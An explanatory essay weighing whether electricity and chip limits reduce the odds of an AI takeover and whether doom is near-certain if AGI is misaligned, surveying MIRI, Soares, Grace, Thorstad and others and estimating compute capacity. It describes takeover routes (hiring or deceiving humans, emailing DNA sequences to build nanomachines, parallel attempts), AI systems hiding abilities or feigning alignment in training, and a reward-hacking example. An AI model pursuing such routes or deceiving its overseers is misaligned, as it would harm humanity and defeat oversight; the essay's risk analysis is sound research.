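# Do Energy and Compute Limits Make an AI Takeover Less Likely, and Is Doom Nearly Certain if AGI Is Misaligned?

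## The two claims and the terms they use

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence worry that developers will build a system that has goals nobody intended and is capable enough to take power from people and keep it. Two claims about this risk are in tension. The first is that a takeover is less likely because AI systems need electricity, chips, factories and human workers. The second is that human extinction or a permanent loss of control is almost certain once an advanced enough system has the wrong goals. Both claims depend on a few terms that writers define very differently.

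### The terms

A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious, and its goals may differ only slightly from the intended ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. He also cites a real case in which researchers rewarded a software agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

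*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence* far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. People disagree about where AGI begins. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified. Ajeya Cotra (2026) disagreed in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* because the model could not yet do things like run a vending machine at a profit, but she added that she would not argue hard over such a vague word.

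In a *takeover*, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a possible takeover in which AI systems come to outnumber people, already run much of the military and the economy, and coordinate to acquire wealth, advanced technology and political control.

*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. Bales splits the idea into domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to feed and house themselves and build decent lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). These can occur separately. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a scenario in which an AGI takes control without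 bloodshed and runs a surveillance state to prevent rival AGIs and human expansion into space. Human welfare otherwise rises quickly in this scenario, so people live well but have no say in where civilisation goes.

*Extinction* means that every human is dead. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives the starkest example, in which microscopic machines spread unnoticed into every bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, so a regional war, a financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. An argument for extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and simple survival would all fail.

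*Doom* here means either extinction or permanent disempowerment, but many people use it more narrowly. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not include disempowerment when asked for the mildest scenario that still counts as doom. In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, Greg Colbourn (2023) defines doom broadly as the loss of most of humanity's potential, but says he mostly thinks of everyone being killed. He also offers sceptics a third definition, in which more than a tenth of the population dies and civilisation ends. Two people who quote the same *p(doom)*, a personal guess at the probability of doom, may therefore be guessing at different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes the same complaint about the figures AI researchers and executives give.

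### Who holds the two claims

The claim about physical limits has two versions. The first is that AI models run on chips that need power, and the world's limited supply of both caps how much work AI systems can do at once. The second is that AI systems depend on the people who staff the power plants, mines and chip factories, so an AI system that killed those people would soon lose the machines it runs on.

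Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, comes close to the dependence version. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra debate when AI systems could sustain themselves without human labour. Lee thinks it will most likely take decades, because machines that work as prototypes take years to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. But his forecast is about robots and supply chains, and he doesn't say that a takeover could not happen before then. He even grants that an AI model might in principle run a whole society much earlier by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse.

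The best-known defenders of near-certainty are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Colbourn also holds this view, as does Rob Bensinger in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger answers the quantity version of the physical claim by arguing that developers currently use far more compute (chips and the calculation they do) to find a capable model than anyone needs to run it afterwards. Soares answers both versions by arguing that thinking is the scarce input. Anyone with an internet connection can already earn money anonymously and hire people for physical tasks, so he thinks a system that thinks well enough will find the physical help it needs.

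### The near-certainty claim as a chain

The quantity in dispute is the probability of doom on the assumption that developers build AGI and it is misaligned. It breaks into three factors:

P(doom | misaligned) = P(attempt | misaligned) × P(success | attempt) × P(doom | success)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that a misaligned system tries to take over, the second is the chance that an attempt works, and the third is the chance that a successful takeover ends in doom.

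For the product to reach 0.95, the three factors must average about 0.983, since 0.983³ is roughly 0.95. Three factors of 0.9, which most people would call high confidence, give only 0.73. A single low factor also makes the claim false. If an attempt has a 70% chance of working, the product cannot exceed 0.7, however sure the other steps are.

For "doom", the third factor is near 1 almost by definition, because a takeover as defined above already takes effectively all power from humans. It falls short of 1 only because doom must be permanent, and people might win control back. They would have more leverage to do so if the AI systems still needed their labour. With that factor at 1, the other two must average about 0.975 for the product to reach 0.95. For extinction, the third factor could be lower, because AI systems that hold all power might not kill everyone. One commenter under Soares's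 post *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover involves even billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. If the third factor for extinction were one half, the product could not exceed one half, however likely the earlier steps were.

Some writers use "takeover" more loosely. Bales argues that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without disempowering humanity in the most radical sense, which would require an extremely strong form of AI power. On his usage, the third factor is an open question even for disempowerment.

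Physical limits mainly affect the second factor, the chance of success, but they can also affect the first, the chance of an attempt. A system that can estimate its own prospects would wait while it lacked the chips or robots to win, so scarcity might lead to fewer attempts rather than more failed ones. The two factors therefore trade off, because a system that chooses its moment more carefully makes fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed.

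Soares distrusts this kind of decomposition because of what he calls the "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, avoids giving any step a very high probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a reassuringly small number. The danger is real, but it is smaller when there are only three steps and when each probability is truly conditional on the step before. For example, an AI system that has attempted a takeover has probably judged its chances to be good, and the second factor should reflect that.

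Colbourn raises a different objection. He thinks doom is the default because any one of several unsolved problems would be enough to cause it, and he lists two technical parts of alignment, human misuse, and failures of coordination. That may be a good argument that developers will end up with misaligned AGI, but most of the list doesn't help show that misaligned AGI would lead to doom. The technical failures are ways AGI could become misaligned, and misuse and poor coordination can cause disaster without any misalignment.

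The chain leaves out ways that doom could happen without a takeover attempt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government. This happens without any attempt at a takeover, and no single day marks the loss of control. The three factors therefore give only the probability of doom through a successful takeover, and the full probability of doom is somewhat higher.

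### Barrier, delay and change of route

A physical limit can rule out an outcome, postpone it, or force the AI systems to reach it by other means. We may therefore learn little about the odds of a takeover just from knowing that AI needs electricity.

A barrier is a limit that makes an outcome impossible. If a takeover were possible only with a machine that the laws of physics forbid, the second factor would be zero.

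A delay makes an AI takeover less likely only if something can stop the takeover in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover which would otherwise succeed has to wait ten years for enough robots, and that each year people have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the scheme and ending it permanently. Its probability of success falls from 1 to about 0.35 (0.9 to the tenth power), entirely because people are watching for it. If nobody is watching, people live ten years longer but the final odds don't change. The delay can even make things worse if the AI systems improve faster than the defences against them.

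Blocking an AI system's best route to takeover lowers its chance of success only by the difference between that route's odds and those of the next best one. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of winning through automated factories and a 50% chance by paying, deceiving or coercing human workers. If a shortage of robots closes the factory route, the risk falls from 60% to 50%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that we can't say much about the overall risk without examining the alternatives.

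One physical fact may play several of these parts at once. Cotra observes that AI systems would have to be *self-sufficient*, meaning able to keep running and multiplying if every human died, before they killed the last person, or they would fail too. While it lasts, this dependence on people is a barrier to extinction for an AI system whose goals require it to keep operating. It only changes the route to takeover, since Cotra also says that AI systems might firmly control the world while people still did key physical jobs.

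The time horizon also matters. If engineers will take thirty years to remove AI's need for human labour, that need is effectively a barrier over the next decade but only a delay in the long run. Much of the disagreement over physical limits is between people considering different time horizons.

### What "misaligned AGI" may mean

The near-certainty claim is conditional, and both words in the condition stretch.

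If "misaligned" means having any unintended goal, the green-tea system is misaligned, but there is no reason to expect it to overthrow anyone. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and he offers two candidates. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, a system assigns far less disvalue to human disempowerment than it should. Under *rapid swamping*, a system values some goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering everyone. He argues that a system may not seize power even if power would be useful to it. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

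"AGI" has an equally wide range of meanings, from a system about as good as a competent professional to one more capable than all of humanity. If Ball was right about Claude Opus 4.5, and if a trivial misalignment is enough, then misaligned AGI has probably existed for some time. On that reading, the claim that doom is nearly certain is hard to take seriously.

Defenders of the near-certainty claim have systems far more capable than people in mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, traces the argument for extinction through 12 speakers, and the argument starts from such systems. Soares gives a more precise condition. Responding to a report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he put 95% on existential catastrophe given systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make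 plans, understand what power would do for them, and are misaligned in a specifically power-seeking way. That condition already includes most of the first factor, the attempt. The 95% therefore depends mainly on whether a determined, superhuman system would win, and a high probability of that is at least arguable.

People disagree mainly about the mixed cases. A human-level system that is bent on power can't draw on science unknown to us, so it has to win with many copies of itself. The number of copies depends on chips and electricity, which makes physical limits matter most in this case. However, the system might not stay at human level if it helped build its successors. The other mixed case is a superintelligence with only a slight flaw in its goals. Colbourn holds that alignment must be perfect once AI is far enough beyond us, because any remaining flaw would expose us to all of the danger.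 Thorstad sees no reason why a small error should grow large enough to cause a catastrophe.

Strengthening the condition makes it less likely to be met. The overall risk is the probability that the condition comes true multiplied by the probability of doom given that it does. Someone could accept 95% for a superintelligence bent on power, think there is a one in ten chance that anyone ever builds one, and put the risk from that path at a little under 10%. Soares puts the total far higher, at about 77%, because he also thinks it very likely that developers will build and deploy such systems.

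## The argument that misalignment makes doom nearly certain

The case for near-certainty rests on four premises:

- More power and more resources help with nearly any goal.
- AI will pass far beyond human ability soon after reaching it.
- People will not get a second try if they build such a system with the wrong goals.
- An AI that is indifferent to people still has uses for the energy and matter that keep them alive.

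The premise about power implies that a takeover attempt is likely. The premises about capability and second tries imply that the attempt would likely succeed, and the premise about indifference implies that losing control would lead to extinction.

Bensinger wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* as a shorter substitute for Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of dangers that Bensinger thought emphasised technical problems over the basics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, explains the whole argument to a general reader in *The Problem*. Yudkowsky and Soares then made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

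Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger don't claim to be certain of doom. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the book's title expresses complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is still possible. Bensinger calls the situation extremely dire but not hopeless, and says he wouldn't be working on the problem if he were totally confident of failure.

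MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That figure allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence and the chance that its goals turn out fine, so they must think extinction is even more likely if a superintelligence is built and misaligned. For example, if they saw a 97% chance that developers build one and a 97% chance that it would be misaligned, they would need to put the chance of extinction given both at about 96% to reach 90% overall. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says that a superintelligence without worthwhile goals would be very likely to cause our extinction.

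### Why power helps with almost any goal

Philosophers and AI researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad starts from Nick Bostrom's version, which says that some intermediate aims would help an agent succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying switched on and gaining resources.

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Shutting the AI down or giving it a new goal would also stop the ball. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death or ill will towards people.

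Some people doubt that AI systems will have goals in this sense. MIRI answers that long projects in the real world run into repeated setbacks, and a system can finish them only if it notices each setback, changes its plan and keeps pursuing the same result. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its tactics when its opponent interferes but always playing to win. Developers want AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, so MIRI expects that the AI they get will also pursue goals relentlessly.

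Bensinger gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the AI having goals of its own. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve something extremely hard, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard involve gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. He claims that today's machine learning is heading towards systems that resemble those random plans more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans.

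The argument depends most on that last claim, which has the least support. Developers train AI models on human writing and then reward the answers that people like, which is very different from drawing plans at random. Bensinger replies that a system can model people without being like them, just as a system that models clouds need not be a cloud. He is right that imitation doesn't guarantee human motives, but that doesn't mean the motives will be close to random.

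Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires more than power being useful. He would not rob a bank, for example, even though the money would be useful. Many agents would have to pursue power, and pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. He finds the evidence for such extreme pursuit weak because much of it comes from very simple systems, such as an agent that had to open chests with keys and learned to collect keys instead. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, which would include avoiding shutdown, but Thorstad argues that this falls well short of showing that AI would disempower everyone.

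In a small test, Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. MIRI's general reply to such evidence is that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values. That is fair, since a deceptive system would have refused too. But the reply only removes a piece of evidence for safety, without supplying the missing evidence that advanced systems would seek total control.

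Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the argument relies on pressures of unknown strength. Commercial demand and training may well push AI systems towards single-minded pursuit of a goal. But these pressures are finite, and a disaster requires a certain degree of single-mindedness. Without estimates of both, we can't tell whether the pressures are strong enough to produce that degree or how long it would take. There are also opposing pressures, because customers will avoid single-minded systems that keep causing damage. People who are nearly certain of doom tend to argue as though any pressure towards single-mindedness must eventually prevail.

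Grace adds that the time span of a goal matters. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. An AI with similarly short-term goals would have little use for a takeover, even if it pursued those goals very hard.

### Near misses and wild misses

Whether misalignment would lead to doom depends a good deal on how badly developers miss the intended goal. People often picture the possible goals as a dartboard, with the few safe ones in a tiny bullseye and disaster everywhere else. MIRI makes a similar point with a lottery. It argues that being unable to predict what a superintelligence would aim for is no reason to give good and bad outcomes equal odds, because most of the tickets lose.

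The dartboard analogy is misleading if developers usually land close to the bullseye and the area just around it is also safe. Grace thinks both may be true. People already expect a future shaped partly by others whose values differ from their own, so the safe area has some width. Incentives widen it, because even very bad people mostly behave well when it is in their interest. To suggest that developers may land close, she points to AI models that generate pictures of faces. Someone drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a model trained on many photographs almost never does. A model that learns human values from many examples might come similarly close to them.

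Grace admits that one kind of failure would defeat this argument. A system might realise that it is in training and pretend to have the intended goal, in which case its real goal could be almost anything.

MIRI also uses human evolution to argue that training will miss the intended goal badly. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up with substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sugar and fat. These worked well until people invented junk food. MIRI thinks training will likewise give AI systems substitutes for the intended goal, which will drift away from it as the systems become more capable. The analogy is a good illustration of how training can go wrong, but it is a single case, and unlike AI training, evolution had no engineers who could test people in new surroundings and correct the result.

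If three in ten misaligned superintelligences were close enough to aligned that they never tried to take over, the probability that a misaligned superintelligence causes doom through a takeover would be at most 0.7.

### Trade or conflict

Even a system with very bad goals has to choose between a takeover and something less risky. Grace notes that control of the universe would help with almost any aim, including her own wish for some good romance, but that taking control would be far too hard for her to be worth considering. An AI could probably take over more easily than she could, but she asks whether the difference is large enough to make a takeover its best move.

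A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a system values total control at 1, a failed takeover at 0, and continued cooperation with people at *c*. If its chance of winning is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile only when

p > c

A system with modest goals might get 90% of what it wants by cooperating, so even an 80% chance of victory would not justify attempting a takeover. If a system wants to fill the galaxy with something, it might get almost none of what it wants by cooperating, so a small chance of victory would be enough. Instrumental convergence implies only that *c* is below 1, but whether a takeover is worth attempting depends on how far below.

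An AI in a weak position, with few chips and no robots, has a low *p*. It may do better by trading its work for resources or by accepting a compromise that gives it some of what it wants. People can make such cooperation more likely by improving their defences, which lowers *p*, or by keeping their promises to AI systems, which raises *c*. But an AI may cooperate only until its position improves, so a deal that people think is lasting may be temporary.

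MIRI rejects trade as a source of lasting safety. Economists since David Ricardo have known that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker partner. MIRI points out that the stronger side has no reason to trade when it gains more by overpowering the weaker one. People did not keep "trading" with horses after they invented the car. This reply is strong if a superintelligence can replace human labour cheaply, but much weaker until it can, because people kept their horses until they had cars that worked. How long trade would protect us therefore depends on how much AI can do without human labour.

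### How far beyond human ability

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add chips far more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull, and AI systems can help design better AI systems. In one year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Bensinger adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed, mathematical ability or extra hardware, might be enough to carry AI past human scientists.

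But progress may be slower in other fields than in Go. Go has fixed rules and a computer can simulate the game perfectly, so a program can learn by playing against itself. Nobody can simulate a new drug or a political coup nearly as well. The year that MIRI mentions also covers only the last part of the progress in Go. Grace gives a longer record for chess, where programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997. If AI systems took even a tenth as long to cover the same range in scientific ability, people would have about four years to study systems of roughly human ability and prepare for stronger ones.

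MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to defeat us for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century. It concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't let anyone shop a hundred times faster. But it thinks they would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and use simulations so that they need fewer tests. It also expects them to favour tiny machines and engineered microbes, because experiments on small things are quicker.

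Grace doubts that a little extra intelligence would do anything like this. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Most human power comes from societies' accumulated knowledge and from cooperation. An AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society, especially if people refuse to give it money, legal rights or positions of authority. People will also have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap.

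This is a good objection to a takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but MIRI assumes a nation of far more capable systems. Grace agrees that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. So the two sides partly disagree about how much thinking AI systems will do in total, which depends on how many chips they have.

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim, which would remove most of these limits. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a critical reply, quotes him as saying that a sufficiently capable system with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that sends back proteins. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins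 in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds more advanced machines.

If Yudkowsky is right, the AI needs only an internet connection, a parcel and one human helper, so its need for power plants and chip factories would not hold it back for long. But this works only if the machines are physically possible, the AI can design them with few experiments, and nobody discovers the plan. Intelligence helps most with the design. It can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, and taking them requires laboratories, materials and time. MIRI's general answer is that the real world offers far more options than a chessboard, so finding a flaw in one plan doesn't rule out the others. That is a good reason not to feel safe, but it is weak support for a probability of doom as high as 95%, because the unknown plans also have to work in the physical world.

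The research group AI Impacts argues, as Cotra does, that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well, because it would not be self-sufficient. The group is responding to Yudkowsky's suggestion that everyone on Earth might fall dead within the same second. Yudkowsky can answer that his AI becomes independent of human infrastructure before it kills anyone. The objection therefore works only against an AI that strikes before it can maintain itself, and Yudkowsky's case for extinction depends on the claim that the AI would become independent first.

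### Whether anyone gets a second try

MIRI thinks the usual engineering approach of releasing a product, seeing what breaks and fixing it won't work for superintelligence, because a mistake that kills everyone leaves nobody to correct it. Tests on weaker systems don't solve the problem, in its view, since an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different position from one that has a chance. Giving someone power in a board game while they can see us watching wouldn't show us whether they would abuse real power. Similarly, an AI with bad intentions could behave well until it had a chance to take over.

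A difference between testing and real use doesn't make failure likely by itself. Most bridges hold their first full load because engineers understand how a small load relates to a large one. We understand much less about how an AI's behavior in tests relates to its behavior in real use, and the AI may be trying to pass the tests. MIRI's premise is strong if a system is already scheming. It is weaker if capabilities grow slowly, because people could spend years catching less capable schemers and learning from them. Slow growth wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because some system would still be the first one able to take over.

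Much of this premise explains why developers might build misaligned AI, but the conditional claim already assumes they have. The premise supports that claim mainly because a successful takeover is final. People who survived a failed takeover would get a second try.

MIRI replies that the AI could have many tries too. It could prepare many approaches and attempt them all at once, and only one would have to work. If there are *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

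P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With 29 attempts it passes 95%.

The formula works only if the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the others, which is unrealistic. People who stop an attempt can shut down the systems involved, fix the weakness it exploited and watch for anything similar. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that any attempt succeeded would never exceed about 19%, however many there were.

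If all the attempts happen at once, people have no time to learn from them, but the attempts may still succeed or fail together because they depend on, for example, the same stolen chips or the same secret. Suppose we think it is equally likely that our defences would stop every attempt or that each attempt would independently have a 20% chance of succeeding. The average chance per attempt is still 10%, but 20 attempts now give only about a 49% chance of a takeover.

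The odds of success can also rise with each attempt. AI systems may learn from failures that nobody notices, and later attempts may come from more capable systems. If the odds start at 10% and grow by a fifth with every attempt, ten attempts give a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. MIRI warns that people may not respond even to clear evidence of danger, because a shutdown will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI. So repeated attempts make a takeover nearly certain only if AI improves faster than our defences do.

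The calculation also fits badly with MIRI's own expectation that a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Such a system would have little reason to attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. Repeated attempts are more likely to come from several systems that can't coordinate, or from systems that expect their developers to replace them soon.

### Why indifference could be deadly

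This premise matters only to the claim that humans would go extinct. MIRI gives three reasons why an AI without malice might still kill everyone. It could use the sunlight, water and air that people need, and even the matter in their bodies. It might see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. If its machines copied themselves fast enough, their heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

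These reasons depend on more than the AI's indifference to people. An AI's need for sunlight and matter endangers people only if getting more of both keeps advancing its goal. People can't build a rival AI once the first one controls the supply of chips. The overheating scenario assumes that self-copying machines can multiply extremely fast, which depends on mining and manufacturing as well as intelligence. An AI might also place a small value on human lives, and people disagree about whether that would be enough to save us. MIRI thinks we are unlikely to survive in any of these ways, because most outcomes a superintelligence might pursue would leave no room for human life.

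### Which kinds of misaligned AGI the argument covers

All four premises hold together for one kind of system, a superintelligence that has a goal with no natural stopping point, gives almost no weight to people, and can build whatever it needs before anyone stops it. A probability of doom near 1 is reasonable for that system, and most of the remaining doubt is about the physical steps. But this description already assumes much of the conclusion, so the argument still needs reasons to think that real misaligned AGI would fit it.

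The case is much weaker for other systems that count as misaligned AGI. A superintelligence that could get nearly everything it wanted through cooperation would have little reason to risk a fight. A system that cared only about finishing this week's task might cheat or resist interruption, but it would gain little from controlling the world next year. People might survive the failures of a human-level system and learn from them.

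Grace makes a similar point by applying the argument to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. They cause harm but have not wiped us out. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that they aren't intelligent enough to overpower everyone else. Grace responds that the argument about AI should then state those differences. Defenders can point to such differences for a relentless superintelligence, but it is much harder to do so for every system with an unintended goal. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

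Anyone unsure which kind of misaligned AGI would come first has to average the chance of doom over the possibilities. For illustration, someone might give a 50% chance to a relentless superintelligence, 30% to a human-level system that wants power, and 20% to a system with only slight flaws. If they put the chance of doom at 97%, 50% and 5% in those cases, their overall figure is a little under 65%. They could therefore agree almost completely with Yudkowsky about superintelligence and still be far from certain that misaligned AGI would lead to doom.

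Bensinger would reject that spread because he expects AI that can do science at a human level to vastly outperform us immediately or very soon afterwards. People would then have almost no time in which they could hope to contain a misaligned system. If the change took several years, the limit that chips and electricity set on the number of AI copies would matter much more.

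## How much AI work the world's power and chips can support

Chips and electricity limit how many copies of itself a human-level AI could use in a takeover. The chips that companies had installed by the end of 2025 could probably have run between a hundred thousand and a few hundred million human-level AI workers, if anyone had had the software. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips one such worker would need.

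### Training one model and running many copies

*Training* a model means feeding it trillions of words and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. *Inference* means running the finished model. Both involve many simple calculations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP.

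Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to adjust it. A training run also processes trillions of tokens in a few months, while one running copy only has to handle the tokens it is reading and writing at the moment.

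Suppose that training took 10²⁶ FLOP, that each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and that one copy writes 50 tokens a second without a break. Then:

- Tokens for the price of training: 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴
- Tokens one copy writes in a year: 50 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹
- Years of work for one copy: 5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 300,000

The compute used for training could therefore run about 300,000 copies for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 1.2 million copies at once as soon as it ended. The real number would be lower, because chips spend more time waiting for data during inference than during training. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed.

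A trained model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing if chips are available to run the copy, whereas raising and educating another human engineer takes more than twenty years.

Worldwide, running AI models (inference) still uses more electricity than training them, because about a billion people use them. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) finds that training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's xAI, took electricity equal to about 0.2% of what all AI used in 2025.

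### How many workers a gigawatt supports

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by Our World in Data. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW) over the year. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power plant.

Only about an eighth of data-centre electricity reaches AI chips. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours, or about 18 GW on average, and the other two-thirds of the electricity went to services like email, video and banking. Within an AI data centre, the chips take about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment.

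Researchers usually measure AI hardware in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) with its share of the server and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined computing power at about 20 million H100s, which gives a similar figure of 1.5 kW per H100 equivalent.

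At 1.4 kW per chip, 1 GW runs about 700,000 chips, which is enough for about 700,000 human-level AI workers if each needs one chip. The table varies the number of chips per worker, using Epoch AI's main estimate that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025 and an assumed human workforce of 3.5 billion.

| H100s per AI worker | Power per AI worker | AI workers per GW | AI workers on 16 million H100s | Power to match the human workforce |
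|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 W | 7 million | 160 million | 490 GW |
| 1 | 1.4 kW | 700,000 | 16 million | 4,900 GW |
| 10 | 14 kW | 70,000 | 1.6 million | 49,000 GW |
| 100 | 140 kW | 7,000 | 160,000 | 490,000 GW |

The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3,600 GW. AI that matched the human workforce would use 14% of that power if it needed a tenth of a chip per worker, and about 135% if it needed one chip per worker.

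A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI worker on one H100 uses 70 times as much power. But that figure for the brain leaves out the energy used to grow, transport and refrigerate people's food. By one rough estimate, the American food system uses about 500 GW, or 1.5 kW per American, which is about what an H100 needs with its cooling. An AI worker can also run for all 168 hours of the week, as many hours as four full-time employees work.

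Chips are scarcer than electricity. All the world's electricity could run about 2.6 billion H100s, 130 times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Ostrovsky adds that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Getting enough electricity to one place is harder. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

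### Estimates of today's "digital workers"

Epoch AI tried to estimate how many chips an AI worker needs from what current models do. It started with its estimates that OpenAI used roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2025 and that these could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make up a human working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

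The central figure is about 0.07 chips per worker, and even the low end of the interval implies only slightly more than one. An independent estimate in *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, is fairly close, with 0.5 hours on an H100 replacing an hour of expert work. Epoch AI's figure implies about 0.2 hours, given that chips run 24 hours a day and its human workers work eight.

Both estimates cover only tasks that AI models can already do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. The remaining tasks may need much more computing, because models often solve harder problems by "thinking" for longer. The IEA estimates that an ordinary request to an AI agent uses about 1.1 watt-hours, and one with long reasoning about 50. The first AI systems to match top human experts may therefore be the most expensive to run, and there would be few of them at first.

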